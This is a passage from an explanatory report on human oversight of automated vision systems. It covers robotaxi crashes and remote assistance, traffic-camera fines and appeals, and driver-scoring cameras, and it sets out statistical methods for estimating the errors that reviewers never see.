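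Carrier Management (2024) reports that most of the woman's body was out of the lidar's view. But a camera on the car's left side recorded her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track her. A person would probably have understood that camera's picture at once.

At 7.7 mph, a car covers 6 metres in about 1.8 seconds, or somewhat longer if it starts from rest. A remote supervisor would have had almost no chance of stopping the movement after it began. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the car could have waited for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. This would remove most of the time pressure, because somebody could check all the cameras while the car was stationary. It works only if the software detects the crash and waits after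 even a minor one, because it can misjudge what kind of crash occurred, as the Cruise car did.

Accounts differ on whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the woman. Carrier Management quotes Exponent's view that the car could not have predicted the accident, while *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* argues that it had several ways to avoid the first impact. Both accounts agree that it should have stayed where it was afterwards.

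NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a Waymo robotaxi hitting a nine-year-old girl outside a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. She came out quickly from between stopped cars. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 mph, braked, hit her, stopped almost immediately and stayed there. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. The girl had minor injuries. The assistant played no part in the braking, for which a distant person would have been far too slow, but was available to help decide when the car should move.

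### Austin: a wrong answer from a person

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended, and Texas law requires drivers in both directions to wait. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

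NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the source of this account, doesn't explain the remote assistant's answer. Connection delay seems an unlikely cause. The car had already stopped for the bus when it sent the question, and the bus's stop arms were still extended when the car left, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown them. A still picture might catch the flashing lights between flashes, but it would still show an extended stop arm. The assistant may have misread the scene, had a poor view or answered too quickly.

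The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and "No" can be an answer to either. Waymo could ask about the lights and the stop arm separately and show the relevant part of the image for each. A wrong "No" can send a car past children crossing the road, which is much worse than the minute's delay a wrong "Yes" causes a passenger, so a second assistant could confirm every "No" about a school bus before the car moves.

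Human drivers did no better at that bus. Of the six vehicles that passed it during the stop, five had human drivers, including one that followed the Waymo car past the bus.

Waymo had an earlier school bus problem with a different cause. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

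Software that removes one reason for passing a bus can't correct a wrong answer from a remote assistant. NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the recall on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after the remedy was supposedly in place. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026).

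Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that the NTSB has also looked into a later incident in Austin, on 25 March 2026. The NTSB's published account of the January incident is still preliminary and names no probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028.

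### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises a driverless vehicle when it requests help. The assistant answers a question, approves a plan or suggests a route, while the software continues to steer and brake. Waymo said in 2024 that its assistants see live images from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional view of what the software has detected, and can replay recent moments. The three-dimensional view saves time but may also encourage automation bias.

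In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this work. The results appear in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Tesla said that its staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. The companies gave these figures for the delay in one direction:

| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140, worst case 500 |
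| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 |
| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to assistant, 80 back |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figures |

Images sent to Waymo's overseas staff and the replies sent back take a total of half a second to transmit, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The delay matters much less when the car is stopped and waiting for an answer, because reading the question and looking at the scene takes the assistant far longer than the transmission does.

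The number of vehicles per assistant is a bigger constraint. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about one for every 43 cars, so assistants can't watch every car continuously. They see the situations in which the software requests help, and the software sends no request when it confidently misreads a scene.

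If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants could handle 8,400 an hour, or nearly three per car, which may be enough on an ordinary day. But if 700 cars sent a request at the same moment, each assistant would have ten to answer, and the last cars would wait about four and a half minutes. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled at intersections and blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Waymo later said that a surge of requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights had caused a backlog.

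None of the seven companies told the senator how often assistants intervene. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the wrong answer in Austin was one error in a thousand answers or one in ten million. If every Waymo car sent one question a day and assistants answered 99.9% of the questions correctly, they would give about three wrong answers a day.

The companies also said that their software can reject dangerous advice. That safeguard failed in the Austin incident, which Markey's office argues casts doubt on the claim. The software asks for help when it is uncertain how to interpret a scene, which is also when it is least able to judge the advice it receives. It could still refuse to act on certain answers. For example, if it has detected an extended stop arm with even moderate confidence, it could keep the car stopped until the arm folds in, whatever the assistant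 says.

The report also criticises Waymo for employing half its assistants abroad, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The concern is reasonable because traffic rules differ between countries, but overseas staffing probably doesn't explain the Austin error, since the assistant was in Michigan.

### Supervised driving in private cars

Far more people supervise a Level 2 system in their own car than work as safety drivers. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is one such system and, despite its name, requires constant supervision. The NTSB cited driver inattention and overreliance on automation in two earlier Tesla crashes, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

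NHTSA has opened several investigations into Tesla since then. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings that its older Autopilot system gives inattentive drivers. In April 2024, NHTSA began checking whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued. In October 2024, it opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It opened another in October 2025, after reports that cars had run red lights or driven into lanes for oncoming traffic.

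Human supervision is particularly hard in poor visibility. Tesla's system relies on cameras, so fog can hide an obstacle from both the software and the driver. A red light is visible to both, but the driver still has to decide whether the car is about to brake late or not at all, as the safety driver in Tempe did.

Many new cars use a camera, usually infrared so that it works in the dark, to check whether the driver is watching the road. Software finds the driver's face and eyes, estimates where the driver is looking, and sounds a warning if they look away for too long. This monitor is itself a real-time vision system, and sunglasses or an unusual seating position can cause it to give false alerts or miss inattention.

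European Union rules have required a distraction warning in all new cars since July 2026. Above 50 km/h, it must sound after the driver has looked down for about 3.5 seconds. In Tempe, the driver last looked down about six seconds before the impact, so such a warning would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before the impact. By the NTSB's calculation, she would then have had roughly half a second to look up, understand the scene and brake fully. That is less than half the average takeover time in the real cars.

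The warning might still have prevented the crash by changing her behaviour earlier. She had looked down 23 times in the previous three minutes, once for 6.9 seconds. Earlier in the trip, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Uber later installed a camera that sounded a chime after several seconds of inattention and sent a report to the driver's supervisor. A private driver has no supervisor, so the car has to respond to repeated inattention, for example by slowing down or locking the driver out of the system.

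In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems, including how well they monitored drivers, and found 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. Newer cars may do better, but even a perfect gaze tracker can't establish that a driver has noticed a hazard. In Näsholm and colleagues' experiment, some viewers missed the woman with the parcel even though they were looking at the screen.

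### Driverless cars with fewer crashes

Waymo's cars have nobody watching them from moment to moment, yet they crash less often than people do in the published comparisons. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues counted the company's crashes up to January 2025 and compared them with police-reported crashes of human drivers, matching the places, road types and kinds of vehicle. The basic calculation is:

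reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes ÷ Waymo miles) ÷ (human crashes ÷ human miles)

Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. In December 2025 the company's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told Axios that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, which is the same reduction of about 92%.

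Errors in the human figures would have to be very large to reverse these differences. People don't report some crashes to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. The researchers also worked for Waymo, though they took its crashes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. An earlier comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re avoided police reports by counting liability claims, and found 92% fewer claims for injuries over 25.3 million miles.

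The evidence on deaths is weaker because deaths are rare. About 1.2 people die in traffic for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. If a fleet drove *M* miles without a death, its true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *M* deaths per mile, at the 95% confidence level. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was below average. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says that Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week.

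Mileage data also reflect the software in use when the miles were driven, a point Koopman makes about mileage-based safety claims in general. Waymo's first school bus fault, for example, came with the August 2025 software release, seven months after the data in Kusano and colleagues' study end. Crash rates would not have revealed the fault anyway, because none of the cars that passed a bus hit anyone.

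Whether Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers around school buses depends heavily on the method. Koopman roughly estimates that they committed about ten times as many violations as human drivers. Another rough calculation suggests they did better. School Bus Fleet cites a survey that put illegal passes in the US at 39.3 million a year, and Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so there are around 12 illegal passes per million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have passed about 24 buses illegally in every week of two million miles. The known cases are far fewer, but most come from Austin, where buses carry enforcement cameras, so many others could have gone unrecorded. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses that each group encountered, and neither estimate includes it.

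The low crash rates are good evidence that a vehicle with no one ready to take the wheel can be safer than a human driver. But they measure the cars together with their remote assistants, so they don't show that human help is useless. To find out how much a safety driver adds, a company would have to run the same software on the same routes with and without one. It could also replay each takeover in simulation to see whether the car would have crashed if the driver had done nothing.

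## What happens when camera outputs become fines or worker scores?

Phone and seatbelt cameras photograph cars through the windscreen without raising an alarm. Software picks out suspicious pictures, and the fine arrives later. Cameras in delivery vans and warehouses also record events, which employers turn into scores. A safety driver has a second or two to correct a car, but a clerk checking a photograph of a driver with a phone can take much longer. The extra time should help reviewers, but an error they miss stays on file, and somebody can lose money, a driving licence or a job because of it.

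### From the windscreen to the fine

The Dutch police system MONOcam consists of a video camera and a laptop. According to the Dutch government's register of algorithms, the software reads each number plate, finds the matching windscreen and checks only the driver's side for hands, electronic devices and phone holders. If it detects a hand with a device that is not in a holder, it saves the photographs as a possible offence.

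The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) shows how many cases remain after each step in that Australian state. These are the figures for 2024:

| Stage | Number | Share of all assessments | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software assesses a picture | 208.4 million | 100% | 1.3% |
| The camera company's staff review it | 2.7 million | 1.3% | 5% |
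| The state revenue office reviews it | 137,000 | 0.07% | 83% |
| The office issues a fine | 114,000 | 0.05% | |

The software can assess one photograph twice, once for a phone and once for a seatbelt, so these figures can count the same car more than once. The fines include some that the state later withdrew.

People reviewed about one assessment in 77. At ten seconds each, the company's reviews would take 7,500 hours a year, or four to five full-time jobs, while reviewing every assessment would take about 340 full-time jobs. The software cleared the other 205.7 million assessments without passing them to a reviewer. If it wrongly cleared one in 10,000, about 20,600 offences went unpunished, and complaints from drivers would not reveal those errors. The transport department audits the software's accuracy every week.

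Victoria has a similar system, which its Auditor-General examined in *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (VAGO, 2026). For every 1,000 vehicles photographed, the software sends 147 pictures to the company's reviewers, who pass 7 to the police, and the police issue 6 fines. In both states, the reviewers dismiss about 95% of what they see, while the officials who make the final decision confirm more than 80%. Experiments on rare targets suggest that the reviewers will tend to overlook real offences. The officials mostly see real offences, so they are more likely to confirm a false one.

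Victoria's process has some protection against this. After an initial check, a team leader at the contractor, Jenoptik, confirms that the camera was in the right place. Two employees then judge the picture independently. If they disagree, a team leader settles the disagreement or sends the picture to the police. The police make the final decision in every case. Independent judgements are a better check than asking one person to approve another's answer, though everyone involved knows that the software flagged the picture.

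VAGO concluded that the process works as intended and reduces the risk of wrong fines. But the department in charge did not verify some of Jenoptik's self-reported performance figures. It also could not be certain which software version the cameras had used from March 2024, and resolved this only with a new version in December 2025.

### A hand at the ear

In November 2023, a Dutch driver named Tim Hansen received a €380 fine, plus €9 in costs, for holding an electronic device at the wheel. In his own account, translated in the AI Incident Database, Hansen said he had only been scratching his head. A person had examined the photograph and confirmed the offence, according to Boing Boing's *man fined for scratching his head* (2024), and Hansen contested the fine.

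He suspected that the training images included few people with an empty hand at their ear. The network could then have learned to flag a hand in that position whether or not it held a phone. This is plausible, but he was guessing about the training data, and his guess doesn't explain why the human reviewer agreed.

If a driver's fingers hide the palm in a still photograph, a reviewer can't tell whether the hand is empty, and neither can a second or third. Several pictures taken over a few seconds, or from another angle, would help more. Victoria lets Jenoptik's staff reject a picture when they can't tell what the driver is holding (the auditors give a wallet as an example of a confusing object). This rule will let some phone users go, but it keeps reviewers from guessing.

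A similar dispute arose in July 2025 after a traffic camera mistook an ice pack for a phone. A woman in the Dutch city of 's-Hertogenbosch had been holding the pack to her face as she drove home from having a wisdom tooth removed. PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* (2025) reports that the fine came in her boyfriend's name because she had borrowed his car. She could connect it with her dentist's appointment, but he might have assumed that she had been on the phone and paid it.

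Reviewers have some reason to make the same assumption. Dutch prosecutors estimate that three-quarters of drivers use a handheld phone while driving at some point, according to DutchNews.nl (2025).

### When the picture is right and the fine is wrong

The largest reversals of 2026 were not mainly due to misread pictures. Western Australia began fining drivers with its new cameras in October 2025 and had issued 53,890 seatbelt fines by 17 April 2026. Drivers asked for 3,381 reviews, and the state cancelled 2,043 fines, or 60% of those reviewed, according to WhichCar, an Australian motoring site. WhichCar later reported a total of more than 81,000 fines, with about 5,700 overturned.

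Drivers there are responsible for their passengers' belts. Some drivers said a child had briefly put the strap under an arm, or a passenger's belt had slipped while they reached for something. The police commissioner said prosecutors dropped cases with a reasonable defence because they had "no reasonable prospect" of a conviction. The software may well have been right about the strap in many of these cases, but it was hard to prove that the driver knew about it, and a photograph of the strap is poor evidence of that.

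In Canberra, the legal document that authorised the cameras covered phones but did not mention seatbelts. The authorities began issuing seatbelt fines on 3 November 2025 and noticed the omission only after months of enforcement, by which time about 13,000 fines were in doubt. When the city introduced its phone cameras, the government promised two checks before each fine, one by the camera company and one by the agency Access Canberra, according to Riotact (2024). Even careful checks of this kind could not have caught the mistake, because the reviewers were looking at photographs and the error was in the legal document.

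Exemptions can also go unrecognized when a camera replaces a police officer, because a person reviewing the photograph cannot see a doctor's letter kept in the car. James Lister, a Queensland committee chair, described constituents who carried such letters to explain why they could not wear a seat belt. In the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), he said that roadside officers had accepted one driver's letter for 38 years, but that the driver had to complete a new form after the cameras arrived.

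Most seatbelt cases in New South Wales also require a reviewer to judge the position of the strap at a single moment, not just whether there is a belt. Cameras accounted for 126,728 of the state's 132,755 seatbelt fines in 2024–25, and 88% of the camera fines were for belts worn incorrectly, according to Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026). A driver judged to be wearing a belt incorrectly is fined 423 Australian dollars.

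Software errors were more prominent in Athens. Leaked figures in Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* (2026) show about 13,000 flagged cases in April and May 2026. Officers reviewed 5,500 and upheld 400. Of the 5,100 they rejected, 3,800 were speeding offences based on average speed, a method that Greek law did not yet provide for, so the 93% rejection rate overstates the software's error rate. The other 1,300 mostly concerned phones and seatbelts. The software had mistaken vapes and dark objects for phones, missed belts against dark shirts and reported unbelted passengers in empty seats.

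Even if all 400 upheld cases were in this second group, only 24% of its reviewed cases would have been valid. A person can recognise an empty seat immediately, so review is useful here if somebody looks at the picture, but officers had not reviewed 7,500 of the cases.

The Greek government instead reported 2,453 confirmed fines between late March and late May. The slight difference in periods can't explain the sixfold gap. The leaked figures may be incomplete or count something else.

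Errors in the rules or software behind a fine can last a long time because they affect every case in the same way. Queensland wrongly issued nearly 1,850 fines over 22 months before the problem became public in 2023, according to *What does a seatbelt-detection camera capture?*. More than 600 drivers had their licences unfairly suspended. The transport minister blamed a human error in the software.

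### What an appeal can find

An appeal corrects a wrong fine only if the recipient realises that it is wrong, decides to contest it and wins:

share of wrong fines corrected = share noticed × share of those contested × share of those won

The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of how many fines are wrong. In Western Australia, 60% of reviews up to April succeeded, while the Greek government says it accepted 52 of 420 objections, or 12%, mostly for medical emergencies. It cites the low rate as proof that the system is reliable. But drivers who think they have no chance may not object, and an authority can lower the rate by judging objections strictly.

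In Western Australia, nobody requested a review of roughly 50,500 of the first 53,890 fines. The drivers who did probably had stronger cases. But if just one in ten of the unchallenged fines could have been overturned, the state would have had to cancel another 5,000, about two and a half times the number it did cancel.

People who pay a fine often lose the chance to benefit if a flaw is discovered later. Access Canberra treats about 6,500 paid seatbelt fines as settled, although they have the same legal flaw as the unpaid ones. Its head argues that the flaw affects whether a court could admit the evidence, not whether the evidence is correct, and says that all 20 fines contested in court have been upheld. That is a reasonable defence of the photographs, but a less convincing reason to treat drivers differently based on whether they paid promptly.

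*AI Camera Fines Dropped* (2026), a statement critical of Western Australia's government, also complains that some drivers paid their fines while others had identical fines withdrawn. On 30 November 2026, the day before four more fixed cameras began issuing fines, a seatbelt campaigner called the system "robodebt on wheels", according to 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026). Robodebt was an Australian scheme that used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments people often did not owe.

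Authorities can correct every case that shares a fault, including those of drivers who never suspected a mistake. Cunningham (2026) reports in *C&AG* that Irish authorities invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences after finding faults in two fixed cameras. Measuring speed is simpler than detecting whether a driver is holding a phone or wearing a seatbelt, but the same remedy would work for faulty cameras that detect phone use.

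### Fewer offences, but uncertain effects on crashes

The case for these cameras is that they change how people drive. In Victoria, the share of road users caught breaking the phone and seatbelt laws fell by about a third, from 0.69% in July–September 2023 to 0.47% two years later. The government had expected the rate to halve roughly every year, which would have brought it down to 0.17% by then.

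Surveys don't show the same improvement. About 52% of drivers admitted to using a phone in both 2022 and 2024. Drivers may have learned where the cameras are, or may put their phones down only when they expect a camera. The state's road deaths rose from 266 to 295 between 2022–23 and 2024–25, but many other things affect that number. VAGO found that the department had not collected the data needed to identify crashes caused by phone use or unworn seatbelts. OECD's *AI Road Cameras in UK and Australia Enforce Traffic Laws, Reduce Offences* (2025), an automatically generated summary of news reports, links such cameras to fewer injuries and deaths. The Victorian audit is a good reason to be cautious about that claim.

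### How a camera scores a worker

Many commercial vehicles have one camera facing the road and another facing the driver. Like the monitors in private cars, the inward camera tracks where the driver is looking. It may also look for a phone, a cigarette or a missing seatbelt, and measure how long the eyes stay closed, which is a sign of tiredness. (EU law bans software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.)

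The outward camera estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, and software divides it by the driver's own speed to get the following time. At 80 km/h, a van 24 metres behind a car is 1.08 seconds behind it. If the software underestimates the distance by 10%, it calculates 0.97 seconds and records an event if the rule requires at least one second. An accurate measurement can also produce an unfair event, because a car that cuts in leaves the van too close for a moment, whatever the van's driver does.

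Warehouse cameras can check for helmets and high-visibility vests, or for people who walk too close to a forklift. The software detects a person, looks for a helmet on their head and records an event if it finds none for a set time. If a shelf hides the top of someone's head long enough, the software can record a missing helmet even though the person is wearing one.

To produce a score, the employer or supplier gives each kind of event a weight and usually adjusts for distance or hours worked. A simple version for drivers would be:

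score = 100 − events per 100 km

Depending on the system, the supplier's staff or a supervisor may look at some clips before they affect a driver's score. Other events go into the score without review. A driver who sees only the final score can't tell which event lowered it or whether the system identified that event correctly.

In 2021, Amazon delivery drivers told the news site Motherboard that Netradyne cameras in their vans flagged them when other cars cut in front of them or when they looked in a side mirror, which they said could cost them bonuses. One said that requests to see the pictures went unanswered. Amazon said that accidents had fallen by 48% in a 2020 trial of the cameras. A system can make a fleet safer and still treat some drivers unfairly. But the drivers' accounts don't give an error rate, and the accident figure comes from Amazon's own trial. Current software may also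 make fewer of these mistakes.

Independent evidence suggests that the effect of monitoring drivers depends heavily on what managers do with the recordings. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health fitted monitors to 315 commercial vehicles and published the results in 2017. A warning light in the cab did not significantly reduce risky driving compared with a control group. When supervisors also watched the clips with drivers and coached them, the odds of risky driving fell to about half those in the control group. The monitors responded to harsh manoeuvres rather than images of the driver, so the trial provides little evidence about the accuracy of vision software. Watching the clips together also gives drivers a chance to point out events that were flagged by mistake.

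### A hundred wrong events a day

Suppose a company has 200 drivers, its cameras record 10 events per driver each day, and 5% of the events are wrong. That makes 2,000 events a day, of which 100 are wrong.

Reviewing every clip for 30 seconds would take 16.7 hours, or just over two working days for one person. The reviewers would also miss some errors, because only one clip in 20 is wrong. If they missed a quarter of the wrong events, in line with the luggage experiments, 25 a day would still count against drivers.

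Appeals cost the company much less. But suppose drivers recognise 40 of the 100 wrong events as wrong, contest a quarter of those and win half of their appeals. The company then corrects five events and leaves 95 on file. A driver who gets a score on Friday may not remember Monday's traffic well enough to object, and one who worries about annoying a manager may not try. Showing drivers each clip on the same day would help them remember. If they then recognised 80 of the errors, and contested and won at the same rates, the company would correct ten.

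The errors may also fall mainly on a few people. If a badly mounted camera or a pair of glasses confuses the software, it can make the same mistake every day. Suppose 20 of the drivers receive half of the wrong events:

| | 20 drivers | Other 180 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong events per driver each day | 2.5 | 0.28 |
| Share of their events that are wrong | 25% | 2.8% |
| Weekly score after 500 km and 50 events | 90 | 90 |
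| Score without the wrong events | 92.5 | 90.3 |

The company-wide error rate is still 5%. If the bonus requires a score of 92, the wrong events cost each of the 20 drivers their bonus and don't affect the other drivers' bonuses.

These drivers are also the most likely to appeal repeatedly, and a manager may take that as a sign that they are difficult. If the company counts disputed events by vehicle as well as by driver, it can see whether a van continues to have disputed events when somebody else drives it.

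## How can errors that nobody reviewed be found?

When people check only a system's alerts, they don't find the events it missed. Disputes from drivers don't reveal these events either, because drivers dispute only what a camera wrongly recorded. Suppose software raises 100 alerts in a month and reviewers find that 70 are correct. The operator knows that precision was 70%, but can't tell from these records whether the month contained 75 real events or 700. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, which also arises when doctors give a definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive.

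### Sampling what the software ignored

The most direct remedy is to draw clips at random from the video that raised no alert and have people watch them. If a share *p* of those clips contains a missed event, the chance that a sample of *n* clips contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If reviewers watch 3,000 clips and find no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 0.1%. But a network of 300 cameras records 10 million ten-second clips in about four days, and 0.1% of those is 10,000. The sample can't rule out that many misses, though it isn't evidence that they occurred. Watching the 3,000 clips takes 8.3 hours. To lower the limit to 100 misses, reviewers would have to watch 300,000 clips without finding a miss, which would take 833 hours.

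The result is even less informative when events are rare. If those four days contained 40 real events and the software missed them all, only about 1 in 80 random samples of 3,000 clips would include any of them. A sample would almost certainly contain no missed events whether the software had caught every event or none. Random sampling works better for common problems, such as workers not wearing helmets.

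People reviewing the sample also miss events, especially when nearly every clip is empty. In the luggage experiment, volunteers missed 30% of targets when one bag in a hundred held one. If reviewers miss events at the same rate, the upper limit rises from 0.10% to 0.14%.

An operator can learn more from the same effort by concentrating on clips that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million clips are in this group. Reviewers watch 1,500 of them and find 15 real events, which implies about 1,000 misses in the group. They watch another 1,500 from the remaining 9.9 million and find none, so the upper limit on the miss rate there is 0.2%, or nearly 20,000 misses. The operator has a good estimate for borderline cases, but knows less than before about events that the software did not register at all.

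### Planting events

An operator can measure the hit rate directly if it knows when and where events happen. Staff can leave bags or walk into closed areas and then check whether an alert arrived, which is the kind of test the French evaluators wanted.

Suppose staff stage 50 intrusions and the system reports 45. The hit rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 97%. If the system also raised 180 correct alerts for real intruders that year, there were probably about 180 ÷ 0.9 = 200 real intruders, so it missed about 20. At the ends of the interval, the number missed would be about 6 or 50. That range is wide, but staff only have to make 50 short walks to get it.

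The estimate holds only if staged events are as hard to detect as real ones. Employees will tend to run tests in daylight, in places they can reach safely, and perhaps in high-visibility jackets, while a real intruder may come at night in the rain. Choosing the time and camera at random would help, as would using people of different heights in different clothes.

Some events are too dangerous to stage as tests. Nobody can light a fire in a busy station, and police might shoot an actor who carries a replica gun. Developers can paste smoke or a weapon into recorded video instead, but this doesn't test how the camera would capture the real event in the site's lighting, and the software may react to the edges of the pasted image rather than to the smoke or weapon itself.

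Airports test screeners by inserting pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags, as in Buser's field study. A control room can similarly add prepared alerts, some correct and some false, to the reviewer's queue. The operator then learns how often the reviewer confirms the correct alerts and rejects the false ones, but not what the software misses. Staging an event in front of the camera tests the software and the reviewer together, and whether a message reaches the patrol. Somebody must then be able to call the patrol off, and at Kenwood High School the cancellation did not reach the officers who were sent.

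### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting the marks in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for two detectors that watch the same scene. Suppose detector A finds 80 real events, detector B finds 60, and 48 of them are the same events:

| | B finds it | B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **A finds it** | 48 | 32 |
| **A misses it** | 12 | ? |

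A found 48 of B's 60 events, or 80%. If A finds 80% of all events and found 80, there must have been 100:

total ≈ 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100

Together the detectors found 92 errors, so both missed 8. A shortcut for finding the number both missed is to multiply the two counts of errors that only one detector found, then divide by the number both found: 32 × 12 ÷ 48 = 8. Detector B can be another program, a different sensor, or staff who report what they see.

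The calculation assumes that A is no more likely to find an event that B found than one that B missed. In practice, darkness, distance and obstructions make events harder for both to find. If another 50 events took place in a dark corner where neither detector could find them, the table would not change and the estimate would still be 100 when it should be 150.

A study of driving data shows how large this error can be. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on scenes with 187,544 labelled objects. Because the labels include objects that both detectors missed, the formula's estimate can be set beside the true figure. The numbers are percentages of all objects at each distance, and the last column applies the shortcut:

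| Distance | Both found it | Camera only | Lidar only | Both missed it | Formula's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| 10–30 m | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 5.6 |
| 30–50 m | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 6.9 |
| Over 50 m | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 | 3.7 |
| All | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 | 5.1 |

Overall, the formula would put the objects missed by both detectors at 5 in 100, when the true number was 31. Statisticians often try to correct for shared blind spots by making separate estimates for easy and hard cases. Splitting the objects by distance barely helps here, since the estimate is less than half the true figure in every row. (The study counted a badly placed box as a miss, so a detector may have noticed some of these objects but put them in the wrong place.)

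An estimate from two detectors is therefore usually a minimum, but it can be too high if one detector works well only by day and the other only at night, because their finds then rarely overlap.

### Rejecting doubtful outputs

Sampling measures errors afterwards, and staged tests measure them in advance. Software can also check outputs as they are produced. The simplest check rejects outputs with low confidence scores, which takes almost no time because the system only compares each score with a threshold.

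*Co-GLANCE* (2026) describes a system for robot teams that sets its confidence threshold so that at least 80% of accepted detections are correct. In its test, the system accepted 31.6% of detections, and 81.6% of those were correct. It treated the other detections as uncertain, which can prompt the robots to look again. The check can't catch the wrong detections it accepts, about 6 of every 100 overall, or objects the detector never drew a box around.

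### Conformal prediction

The limit for rejecting a model's outputs is often a guess. Conformal prediction instead uses examples with known answers to calculate how cautious the outputs must be to keep the error rate below a chosen level. The result can be a threshold for an alarm or, for a classifier, may be a set of labels, such as "suitcase or bin bag", that contains the right one at least 95% of the time.

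Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, sets such a threshold in three steps. Collect *n* images that are known to show fire or smoke and that the model has not trained on. Sort their scores from lowest to highest. For a target miss rate α, use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold, where

*k* = α × (*n* + 1), rounded down

With 99 images and a target of 5%, *k* is 5, so the system raises an alarm for any image that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest score among the 99. A new fire image of the same sort is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. At most five of those places are below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%.

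Sandireddy applied this method to two public detectors and 4,306 images. At the common threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. For a target miss rate of 5%, the method gave typical thresholds of 0.277 and 0.420. Both detectors then missed just under 5% on average and raised false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of the harmless images, depending on the detector and on how the software combined the boxes. The operator calculates the threshold beforehand, so this adds no delay to an alarm.

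A 1% target raised false alarms to between 6.7% and 21.9%. The detector drew no box on some images with a small, distant fire or a faint plume, so those images scored 0.00 and no useful threshold can recover them.

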